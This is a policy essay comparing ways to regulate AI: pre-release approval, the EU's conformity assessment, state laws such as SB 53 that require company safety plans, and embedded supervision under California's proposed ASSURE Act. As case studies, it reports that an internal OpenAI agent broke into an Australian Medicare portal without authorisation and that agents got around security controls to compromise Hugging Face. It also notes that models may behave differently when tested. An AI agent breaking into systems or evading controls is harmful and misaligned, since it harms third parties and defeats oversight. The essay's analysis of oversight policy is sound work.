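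While the model trains, the regulator would write a list of requirements for it. The FAA's lists for aircraft are very concrete. One rule requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds rules for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft. For an AI model, the regulator might set a maximum rate of biased answers on a standard test. If partly trained versions showed that the model could browse the internet by itself, the regulator might also require it to follow websites' instructions to automated visitors.

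The company would then run the tests and argue that the model meets each requirement. Officials would have white-box access, repeat a sample of the company's experiments without saying in advance which ones, and develop private experiments of their own. A company that failed a requirement could offer more evidence. It could also change the model, which would mean redoing many of the tests, or ask to release the model in a more limited setting where the requirement didn't apply.

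Salvador doesn't think a government could introduce approval right away. He grades twelve practical challenges and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval won't succeed without much more work on them. Researchers would first need better tests, policymakers would have to specify what makes a model ready for release, and the government would need ways to detect large training runs. Before the scheme began, it would also need protection for whistleblowers, secure handling of companies' secrets, a better way of choosing which models to review, and ways to keep delays short. Anderljung and colleagues warn that rules written too early could lock in bad requirements, and that a regulator without enough expertise could fall under the industry's influence.

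Salvador graded secret large-scale training as a "shallow" problem, partly because a 2023 executive order already required reports on the location and capacity of large computing clusters. That grade is now harder to support because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Training on this scale is still expensive and hard to hide, but a new regulator would have to rebuild the reporting system.

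### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The main enacted example of a check before release is the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use, so a general-purpose model doesn't need one merely because it is powerful. Article 43 determines who does the assessment, and the 2026 digital omnibus amendment set new starting dates.

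| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, hiring, education and most other listed uses | The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
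| AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

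A provider that assesses itself checks that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, and that it developed the AI system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database. If Earnest scored applicants in Europe, it would complete these steps itself and could use the model without an official's approval.

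For credit and hiring, the EU has adopted only part of the approval model. The law and the standards set out what a company must show to prove that it complies, but the company can release its system without waiting for a regulator's decision. The company's declaration of compliance still has some value, because a false one gives a later examiner a specific claim to disprove. But whether companies declare honestly depends on that later examination.

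In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) broadly supported the Commission's first draft of the AI Act but asked for stronger safeguards around internal checks and for criteria precise enough to verify. The final Act kept self-assessment for most listed uses and left much of the detail to the delayed technical standards.

Precise criteria can also be wrong. The draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argued that this clashed with basic statistics. Nobody can tell whether a dataset is free of errors without knowing the truth it is supposed to record, and privacy or copyright law may keep a company from obtaining a complete one. Legislators softened the rule to require only that data be "sufficiently representative"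 and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Companies can now meet the requirement, but an assessor has to decide what "sufficiently" means.

Kretschmer and colleagues also doubted the draft's requirement for human oversight. Many systems make too many decisions for people to review each one, a sample may miss rare failures, and people may react too slowly to prevent harm. They would rather rely mainly on liability and regulate the data that goes into a system.

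### Objections to any check before release

Some objections apply whether a regulator, a notified body or the company itself does the checking. The most serious is that nobody knows how to test a frontier model well enough. The FAA can cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial rocket launch at 0.0001, but no one can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Salvador quotes FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who argue that approval suits products with large samples and well-defined risks. A clinical trial can measure a drug's effects in thousands of patients, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, and each new tool or prompting technique can change what it does.

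A list of requirements also covers only the failures someone has imagined. The FAA requires that a flight attendant can enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated, because someone thought of that possibility. Salvador accepts that regulators may not foresee new kinds of harm from AI, and that several small failures could combine into a large one even if the model passes every individual test. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

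Supporters reply that a regulator doesn't need a precise probability to make a sensible decision. It could require companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as regulators do in some other dangerous industries. It could also give limited permission. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that if tests find no severe risk but leave a lot of doubt, the developer might restrict who can obtain the weights and watch the model closely for a year or so. An examiner who waits for evidence from actual use is no better off with rare disasters, because they have nothing to examine until one happens.

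These are fair replies, but part of the objection still stands, because limited release relies on use to finish the testing. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. The objection is much weaker for a credit model, because a lender can do most of the necessary testing before launch. So approval is least practical for frontier models, where the case for it is strongest, and most practical for systems whose harms a company can often put right afterwards.

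A company can also cheat on a good test. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million cars that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. Regulators learned the truth in August 2015, when an employee told them against supervisors' instructions. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after Boeing had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. These crashes happened abroad, so they don't appear in the excellent safety record of American airlines that Salvador cites as evidence for certification. Repeating a secret sample of experiments, as in *Certified Safe*, is a sensible response to the risk of cheating, and European self-assessment doesn't include it.

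#### When the model changes

A certificate covers only the version tested, and even an unchanged model can become less accurate as its data goes out of date. Kretschmer and colleagues note that a dataset that was accurate when a company built a system can become misleading as people's behaviour and circumstances change.

The regulator has to decide how big a change to an approved model must be before it needs new approval. If every change needed it, companies would put off useful repairs, including security fixes, and a three-month review would mean that customers never got a model less than three months old. But a company that never had to seek new approval could get a cautious model approved and then retrain it into a reckless one.

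The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A provider can describe planned changes in its first assessment, and a system that keeps learning after deployment doesn't need another assessment if it changes in those ways. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a similar power to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. Approving changes in advance works well for a credit model that a lender refits every quarter on new repayment data, because the lender can say beforehand what will change and by how much. It works less well for a frontier model, because the developer may not know what the next round of training will do.

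Salvador would have developers notify the regulator when they retrain a model to fix a safety problem, and repeat some of the tests while the model stays in use. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a light reassessment about every three months and before any large update, along with the ability to withdraw a model quickly. A developer can quickly withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but it can't recall weights it has published, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model without telling a regulator.

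These procedures reduce the problem by adding supervision after release. A regulator that adopts them will need examiners as well as an approval office, because someone has to check whether changes the company calls minor are in fact minor.

#### Use inside the company

A check tied to public release can miss risks that arise earlier. Anderljung and colleagues observe that developers often use a model internally and have paid workers test it before releasing it widely. Some developers may never release the model and instead use it to develop other products. An employee could misuse such a model, or the model could cause damage through its access to the company's systems.

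This gap matters mainly for frontier models. Under the AI Act, a bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use must assess it just as a vendor would. In *Certified Safe*, the company needs permission before training starts, and using the finished model internally without permission would be illegal. Such use would be hard to detect, because a company could copy a model after an officially supervised training run and quietly give it to its engineers. Salvador calls this a deep problem and relies partly on whistleblowers, as in the Volkswagen case. An approval office that deals with the company only when it applies is unlikely to notice by itself.

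### Objections to requiring permission

Delay is mainly an objection to licensing and official approval, because a company that assesses itself still has to do the work but doesn't have to wait for a regulator's decision. Clinical trials can take as long as a decade, and the regulator's review adds more time.

Salvador replies that the regulator can plan the final tests during the model's training, which usually takes several months, and can check results as they arrive. Most experiments on a model also take far less time than a clinical trial. Agencies can get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved many more of them. But 11 months would still be very long in AI, where Salvador estimates that no company's lead lasts more than a year. *Certified Safe* treats delay as another deep problem,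 partly because it could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

A few months' delay may be reasonable for a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A delay is harder to justify for a routine update to a credit model, especially if the old model is less fair than the new one. This supports the EU's choice to let most providers assess themselves, provided that regulators then inspect enough of them to make a false declaration risky.

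Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. They can more easily afford lawyers and test engineers, and Salvador notes that companies with more products to approve tend to get faster decisions and lighter demands for evidence. Compliance costs, including those of self-assessment, always weigh more on small companies, but a licensing requirement can also keep a newcomer out altogether. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but their employers would be well placed to obtain the first licences.

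Anderljung and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Salvador thinks the problem is minor because only a few rich companies can afford to train models large enough to need approval. That may not last. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at the threshold will fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million in 2028, as chips and training methods improve.

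Some of those cheaper models would need fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so would not be reviewed, while others would still exceed the threshold and subject much smaller companies to a process designed for very large ones. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models but burden more small developers, and raising it would do the reverse. Salvador suggests several tiers, with simple reporting for smaller training runs and full certification for the largest. But if the tiers depend mainly on computation, a dangerous model trained with little of it would get only the lightest check.

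## The case for company safety plans that the state verifies

A regulator can't set a good approval test for a frontier model if nobody yet knows how to test one. Some American states have therefore adopted an approach that supporters call "trust but verify". A developer must write and publish its own safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but it can release a model without waiting for an official's decision. The state can penalise the developer for breaking the plan or misdescribing what it has done.

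### How a company's plan becomes a rule

A safety plan, which the laws call a framework, describes the dangers a company will look for, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. Without a law, a developer that broke this promise would mostly risk embarrassment. The laws make breaking it a violation in itself, so the state doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone got hurt.

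The Earnest case illustrates how much easier it can be to prove that a company broke its own policy than to prove that its models caused harm. Officials needed data and a statistical analysis to show that the lender's models harmed some groups of applicants. Massachusetts also alleged that the lender had skipped the fair-lending certifications its own policy required, which officials could check by asking for the certificates.

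The state frontier laws wouldn't cover a lender like Earnest, but insurance regulators do something similar when they ask an insurer for the AI programme it wrote.

### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

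SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that *Certified Safe* proposed for federal approval. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

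| Duty | When the company must act | What the state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Before and during the work the framework covers, with a review every year | Whether the company did what it wrote |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | By the time it releases the model | Whether the report is complete and true |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives the state | Whether the summaries match the company's own assessments |
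| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether the company reported on time and accurately |

Only large developers have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists subjects the framework must cover, including the company's governance, its protection of unreleased weights, its response to incidents and independent assessments. The law leaves the company a lot of room on assessments, because the framework has to describe how the company approaches the use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require a yearly audit.

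A company's framework under SB 53 can govern all three stages: security before training, testing before release, and monitoring afterwards. California receives some documents early, but no official has to finish reading them before the company goes ahead. Almost all the enforcement therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the grid of rule timing and scrutiny timing, where officials check past choices after deployment. SB 53 is unusual mainly because the company writes much of the rule, and less because of its timing.

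The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years so that a later investigator can compare the two. The attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

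### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting AI safety laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because all are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the law would take effect on 1 January 2027 and require developers to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, while New York is creating a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience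 examining companies that have more information than it does.

The main open question about this family of laws has been whether to require outside audits. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, noted that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were then considering bills that would have required frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. Under SB 53, somebody has to suspect that a company has broken its plan before anyone investigates, whereas an auditor would check every year regardless. Annual audits also cost more and depend on a supply of competent auditors.

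### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned *The California Report* from a group led by three academics and policy experts. The report didn't endorse any bill, but set out principles for a field where evidence is thin and mostly held by companies. It argued that policymakers shouldn't wait for observed harms, because simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies also provide evidence. It recommended that companies publish more about their data, security, pre-release testing and post-release effects, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators who check what companies publish.

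*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that a government that writes detailed rules now may entrench ones that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this "evidence dilemma" by making companies disclose what they know, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

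A legislature that wanted to require a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge in 2026 would have to guess which test works. If it instead required every developer to publish its testing methods and report its failures, by 2028 it could see which companies caught problems and make the best method compulsory. Until then, each company would have to follow the method it had chosen.

This is a strong argument against freezing the details of a test into law, but a weaker one against firm requirements in general, because some measures are useful under almost any view of the risk. Companies should protect their model weights from theft, for example, whether the most dangerous models turn out to be good at biology or at hacking. Disclosure also helps only with dangers that give some warning. If the first clear evidence of a risk is a disaster, even a well-designed reporting system can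 only record it afterward.

Disclosure laws can also lock in bad choices. *The California Report* stresses that early decisions, such as those made in designing the internet, set a course that is hard to change. The report uses this mainly to argue for considering safety early, but it applies equally to the definitions in a transparency law. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California's first decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape its policy for years. If a category of incident falls outside the law's definition, the state gathers no evidence about it and may conclude that it's rare.

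The two reports aren't independent. Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first, helped write the second and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer of the second report now works for the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, and one of the second report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Their experience is relevant, but neither report is an outsider's assessment of whether SB 53 works.

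### A test: the Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows what this kind of law might catch. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

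The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that four agencies were affected.

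OpenAI found the breach itself by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The Australian authorities learned of it from OpenAI after a delay.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
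| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

Of the 92 days, about 54 passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the middle period. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August under California's 15-day deadline, two weeks before its email, and by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline. A designated office with staff on duty might have saved most of the last nine days. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to find breaches sooner, and may discourage it from looking.

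SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The Medicare breach didn't kill or injure anyone, and it caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's email described an agent exploiting a flaw in somebody else's server. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to the California government. The state may pass reports to the federal government, but the law makes no provision for telling the foreign country whose system a model has entered.

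This is a serious gap for a law meant to generate evidence. Regulators would want to study near misses, because they can learn from them without anyone being hurt. *Trust but Verify* lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that became real in the law's first year, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California could widen the definition to cover any unauthorised intrusion by a model, whatever the damage. It would then receive many more trivial reports and need people who could pick out the important ones.

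The breach also shows the limits of the alternatives. An approval office that judged models only at public release would have had no authority over this agent, because OpenAI was still using it internally. An examiner who visited later could have found the breach in OpenAI's logs, but only by knowing what to search for among billions of runs. SB 53 at least addresses the dangers of internal use. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, and large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use.

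### What Australia decided

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were "inadequate", although the company had cooperated well since. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked for hostile hackers but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. That is much broader than California's definition, because an AI system can behave in ways its developer didn't intend without injuring anyone.

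The review supported the premise of "trust but verify", that developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else and that governments need their cooperation. But it argued that cooperation wasn't enough. Because companies have strong commercial reasons to build capable systems quickly, it called for regulation that creates equally strong incentives for safety, with real consequences for harmful conduct.

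On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six obligations for companies that develop the most sophisticated models:

- secure their models while building and running them
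- look for serious risks and deal with them
- let independent assessors test their models
- tell the government quickly when a significant incident happens
- make their safety and security plans public
- keep their practices up to date as standards change

Most of this resembles SB 53. The important additions are a new, dedicated regulator and independent evaluation, which California leaves largely to the company's framework. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. At the time of the announcement, it had no bill and hadn't settled the penalties, the deadline for reporting incidents, or how powerful a model must be before the rules apply. If the final definition of a significant incident requires injury or large losses, the law could fail to cover a repeat of the breach that prompted it.

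### Who sets the standard

Critics of these laws object that companies that write their own rules will write easy ones. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB 53 passes the legislature* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and it is clearly weaker on this point. SB 1047 would have let the state argue that a model was too dangerous to release. Under SB 53, a company that honestly publishes a poor plan and then follows it has mostly complied.

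Supporters answer that the law fixes the subjects a framework must cover, so a company can't leave out the security of its weights. They add that publication lets researchers, customers and journalists compare plans, and that a developer whose rivals all test for a danger will find it awkward to explain why it doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. A company that could once drop a voluntary promise unannounced during a competitive race now has to do so in public.

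These answers are reasonable for companies that care about their reputation. But the law can also discourage ambitious plans. A company that promises ten difficult tests can break more promises than one that promises two, so lawyers will probably advise their clients to promise less. A legal minimum would help, because a company that went beyond it would not be the only one at legal risk.

The penalties are too small to ensure compliance on their own. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose finishing a promised test would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $20 million, an invented but modest figure. Even if the state were certain to find out, a single maximum fine would be one-twentieth of what the company saved by skipping the test. A court might count several violations, and the publicity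 could hurt more than the fine. Still, a law that relies on companies keeping their promises should make breaking them more expensive.

### Plans too vague to break

A company might write in its safety framework that it "will take appropriate steps to reduce serious risks before release". It's hard to imagine evidence that would prove the company had broken that promise. The company could instead promise not to release a model until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards and the company has fixed every serious failure. An investigator could check that with a contract, a timesheet and a list of fixes.

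SB 53 requires a framework to *describe* the company's approach to each subject, which leaves a lot of room for commitments too vague to check. *Trust but Verify* says California must decide early how much detail to demand. A plan with too little detail can't be enforced, but demanding too much would have officials telling companies how to test models before anyone knows the best way, which the law was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise would let each company choose its tests but require it to state its commitments clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether it kept them.

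SB 53 also lets a company change a precise plan that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. This stops the company from dropping a safeguard quietly, but it could still drop one openly just before a release, when the safeguard would have mattered most.

### Trust without verification

The hardest objection to answer is that the state has limited means of verifying the plans. Under SB 53, California officials receive documents from developers and can check them for gaps and contradictions. But the emergency office has no standing right to enter a developer's premises, query an unreleased model or inspect its weights. Officials who read a company's summary of its internal risks have little to compare it with except the company's other statements. The public can check even less, because those summaries are confidential.

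Verification has to come from elsewhere. An employee may report that the company skipped a test. Members of the public can report incidents to the state through a channel described in the bill text published by Sidley, a law firm. Outside evaluators may publish results that contradict the company's. Once the attorney general suspects a violation, the office can demand records, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. These are real checks, and a company that lies in a published report leaves written evidence against itself. But each check depends on someone outside the government noticing a problem first. They probably wouldn't have led to the discovery of the Medicare breach before OpenAI's own review did, because it was one event among billions of runs and Services Australia hadn't noticed the intruder.

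*Trust but Verify* concedes part of this, saying that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and treating SB 53 as a first step that later laws should build on. That is fair for a law less than a year old, but it means that California is for now relying on the companies' honesty in the areas it is least able to check. The published plans would be much more useful to an official who could go into the company and watch whether people followed them.

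## The case for continuous supervision inside the company

At American nuclear plants and the largest American banks, officials follow one company for years, reading its internal reports and questioning its staff without waiting for it to apply for approval or for the next inspection. Some researchers want governments to oversee frontier AI developers in the same way, and in December 2026 a California lawmaker introduced a bill that would create a version of this supervision.

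### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can obtain a company's private information without first suspecting it of wrongdoing, and they can use their own judgement about how to respond.

The first power would let supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, sit in on meetings and look at new products before launch. Massachusetts also obtained internal messages from Earnest, but only once it was investigating the company. The second power would let supervisors give informal advice, require a change in how the company works, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. A legislature would give supervisors this authority by banning some activity, such as training a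 model with more than a certain amount of computation, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

Wills would have supervisors start gently. Developers would send them regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would pass good practices from one developer to another. Supervisors would use their stronger powers only if they found serious risks.

A supervisor would probably want most of the evidence the company's own safety team relies on. That could include records of a model's written reasoning, logs of what its agents did (with customers' details removed), and versions of the model without trained refusals, which companies use to test for dangerous abilities. Supervisors would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

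Wills prefers discretion to fixed rules because frontier AI changes quickly and many of its worst risks are still speculative. Suppose a legislature had required developers to test, before each release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company could obey this rule while its unreleased agents broke into other people's websites. To address this, legislators would have to agree on a new rule and pass it. A supervisor who heard about the first break-in could ask the company the next morning what else its agents could reach, and ask its competitors the same question that week.

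Fixed requirements also let a company get good at the particular test officials will look at, whereas a supervisor can ask for something different next month. And if a feared danger turns out to be unreal, the supervisor can stop asking about it without waiting for a repeal. That advantage depends on officials being willing to drop a subject, and Wills himself warns that the scope of supervision may grow over time.

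His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits the argument to cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. A lender like Earnest would fail the first condition, because a ban on certain inputs and an occasional look at its files could deal with most of what Massachusetts alleged. The same is true of most hiring and insurance software.

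Wills thinks frontier developers meet all three conditions. The first is hard to establish because laws such as SB 53 are so new that nobody yet knows how much they can achieve. The third is a prediction, and the best evidence for it comes from industries that have had supervisors for decades.

### Resident inspectors and bank teams

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places "resident inspectors" in on-site offices at American nuclear plants. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assign teams to the largest banks. The arrangements described below are traditional, and the agencies adjust them from time to time.

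| | Nuclear plants | Largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who the supervisors are | Usually at least two NRC inspectors at each site | Teams from the agencies; the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest in 2014 |
| What they see | The control room, operators' logs, repairs and safety tests | Internal risk reports, some of them daily, and regular meetings with managers and directors |
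| How a concern escalates | A finding graded by colour from green to red, then extra inspections, then an order that can shut the plant | A written finding, then a lower rating, then an agreement to fix the problem, then a legal order or fine |
| How postings rotate | At most seven years at one plant | About five years for the head of an OCC team |

A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading about what happened overnight and asking the operators about it. Then she might watch a crew test an emergency pump. Federal rules give her immediate access to the plant and forbid employees to warn one another that she is coming, so she sees the work much as people do it when no inspector is watching.

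Bank supervisors spend much of their time reading a bank's reports for anything odd. They also meet the people who wrote the reports, and may ask a manager how she became comfortable with a particular decision. Several times a year they study one subject in depth. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its risks competently, and check the underlying data when the answers look incomplete or the question is especially important. An AI supervisor could work the same way, by asking how a developer decides that an agent is safe to run and then repeating one experiment that had a surprising result.

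Supervisors don't need to work on site to provide continuous supervision. British bank regulators generally don't, and most of the evidence at an AI company is digital. Being on site would help mainly when supervisors want to study a model's weights, because they could use the company's own machines instead of making a copy that someone might steal.

Inspectors who work on site can also miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run for about six more weeks. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to save the owner money.

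### California's ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, which isn't law but would strengthen SB 53. She introduced it because, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), nobody can be sure whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of what the public knows comes from companies that chose to disclose it.

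In one of those incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer who described hundreds of agents that coordinated with each other, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
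| "Large" developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
| Use inside the company | Large developers send the state summaries of the risks | Developers must assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally |
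| Outside oversight | Large developers describe their approach to outside assessors | The state assigns embedded evaluators to large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The switch from revenue to research spending matters because it would cover a laboratory with plenty of investors' money but no product yet.

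An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor stationed inside the company with continuing access to its work. Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one, as a company that hires its own auditor can. The bill also separates two powers that Wills combines. The evaluators would gather information inside the company, while the Office of Emergency Services would have the power to issue emergency orders. The evaluators would therefore not have to decide whether to shut down a project run by people they work beside every day. The drawback is an extra step, because the evaluators have to convince an office with no first-hand experience of the model.

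The evaluators' usefulness will depend on terms that legislators can still change as the bill moves through committees. Evaluators need access to unreleased models, the logs of internal agents and the employees who run those agents, since California already gets risk summaries written for the state. They should be able to report to the state without the company editing their findings. If developers pay for the evaluators, the money should go through the state so that no company can cut the budget of an evaluator it dislikes. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits by AI evaluators and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

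OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal illustrates what AB 1 might change. Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill would extend reporting to the loss-of-control incidents of the summer of 2026. If its 24-hour deadline runs from discovery, as SB 53's deadlines do, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 13 August, four weeks before it emailed Australia. If an evaluator had asked in June who was reading the logs of internal agents, OpenAI might also have documented the breach in fewer than the 54 days it took. An emergency order can also require a developer to disclose information about an incident, which could help the state warn the owner of the affected system.

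State Senator Josh Becker introduced a companion bill, SB 27, that would give officials much wider discretion. Developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the share that goes to frontier research, or delay a company's use of a new model to automate its own research. With those powers, officials would set the pace of the whole field. Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he wouldn't have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, when he would have worried more about officials misusing it. He now thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and that the risk of misuse is worth taking.

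California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups sponsor both bills, but Congress could override them. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though nobody had formally introduced it when the California session opened.

### Silicon Valley Bank

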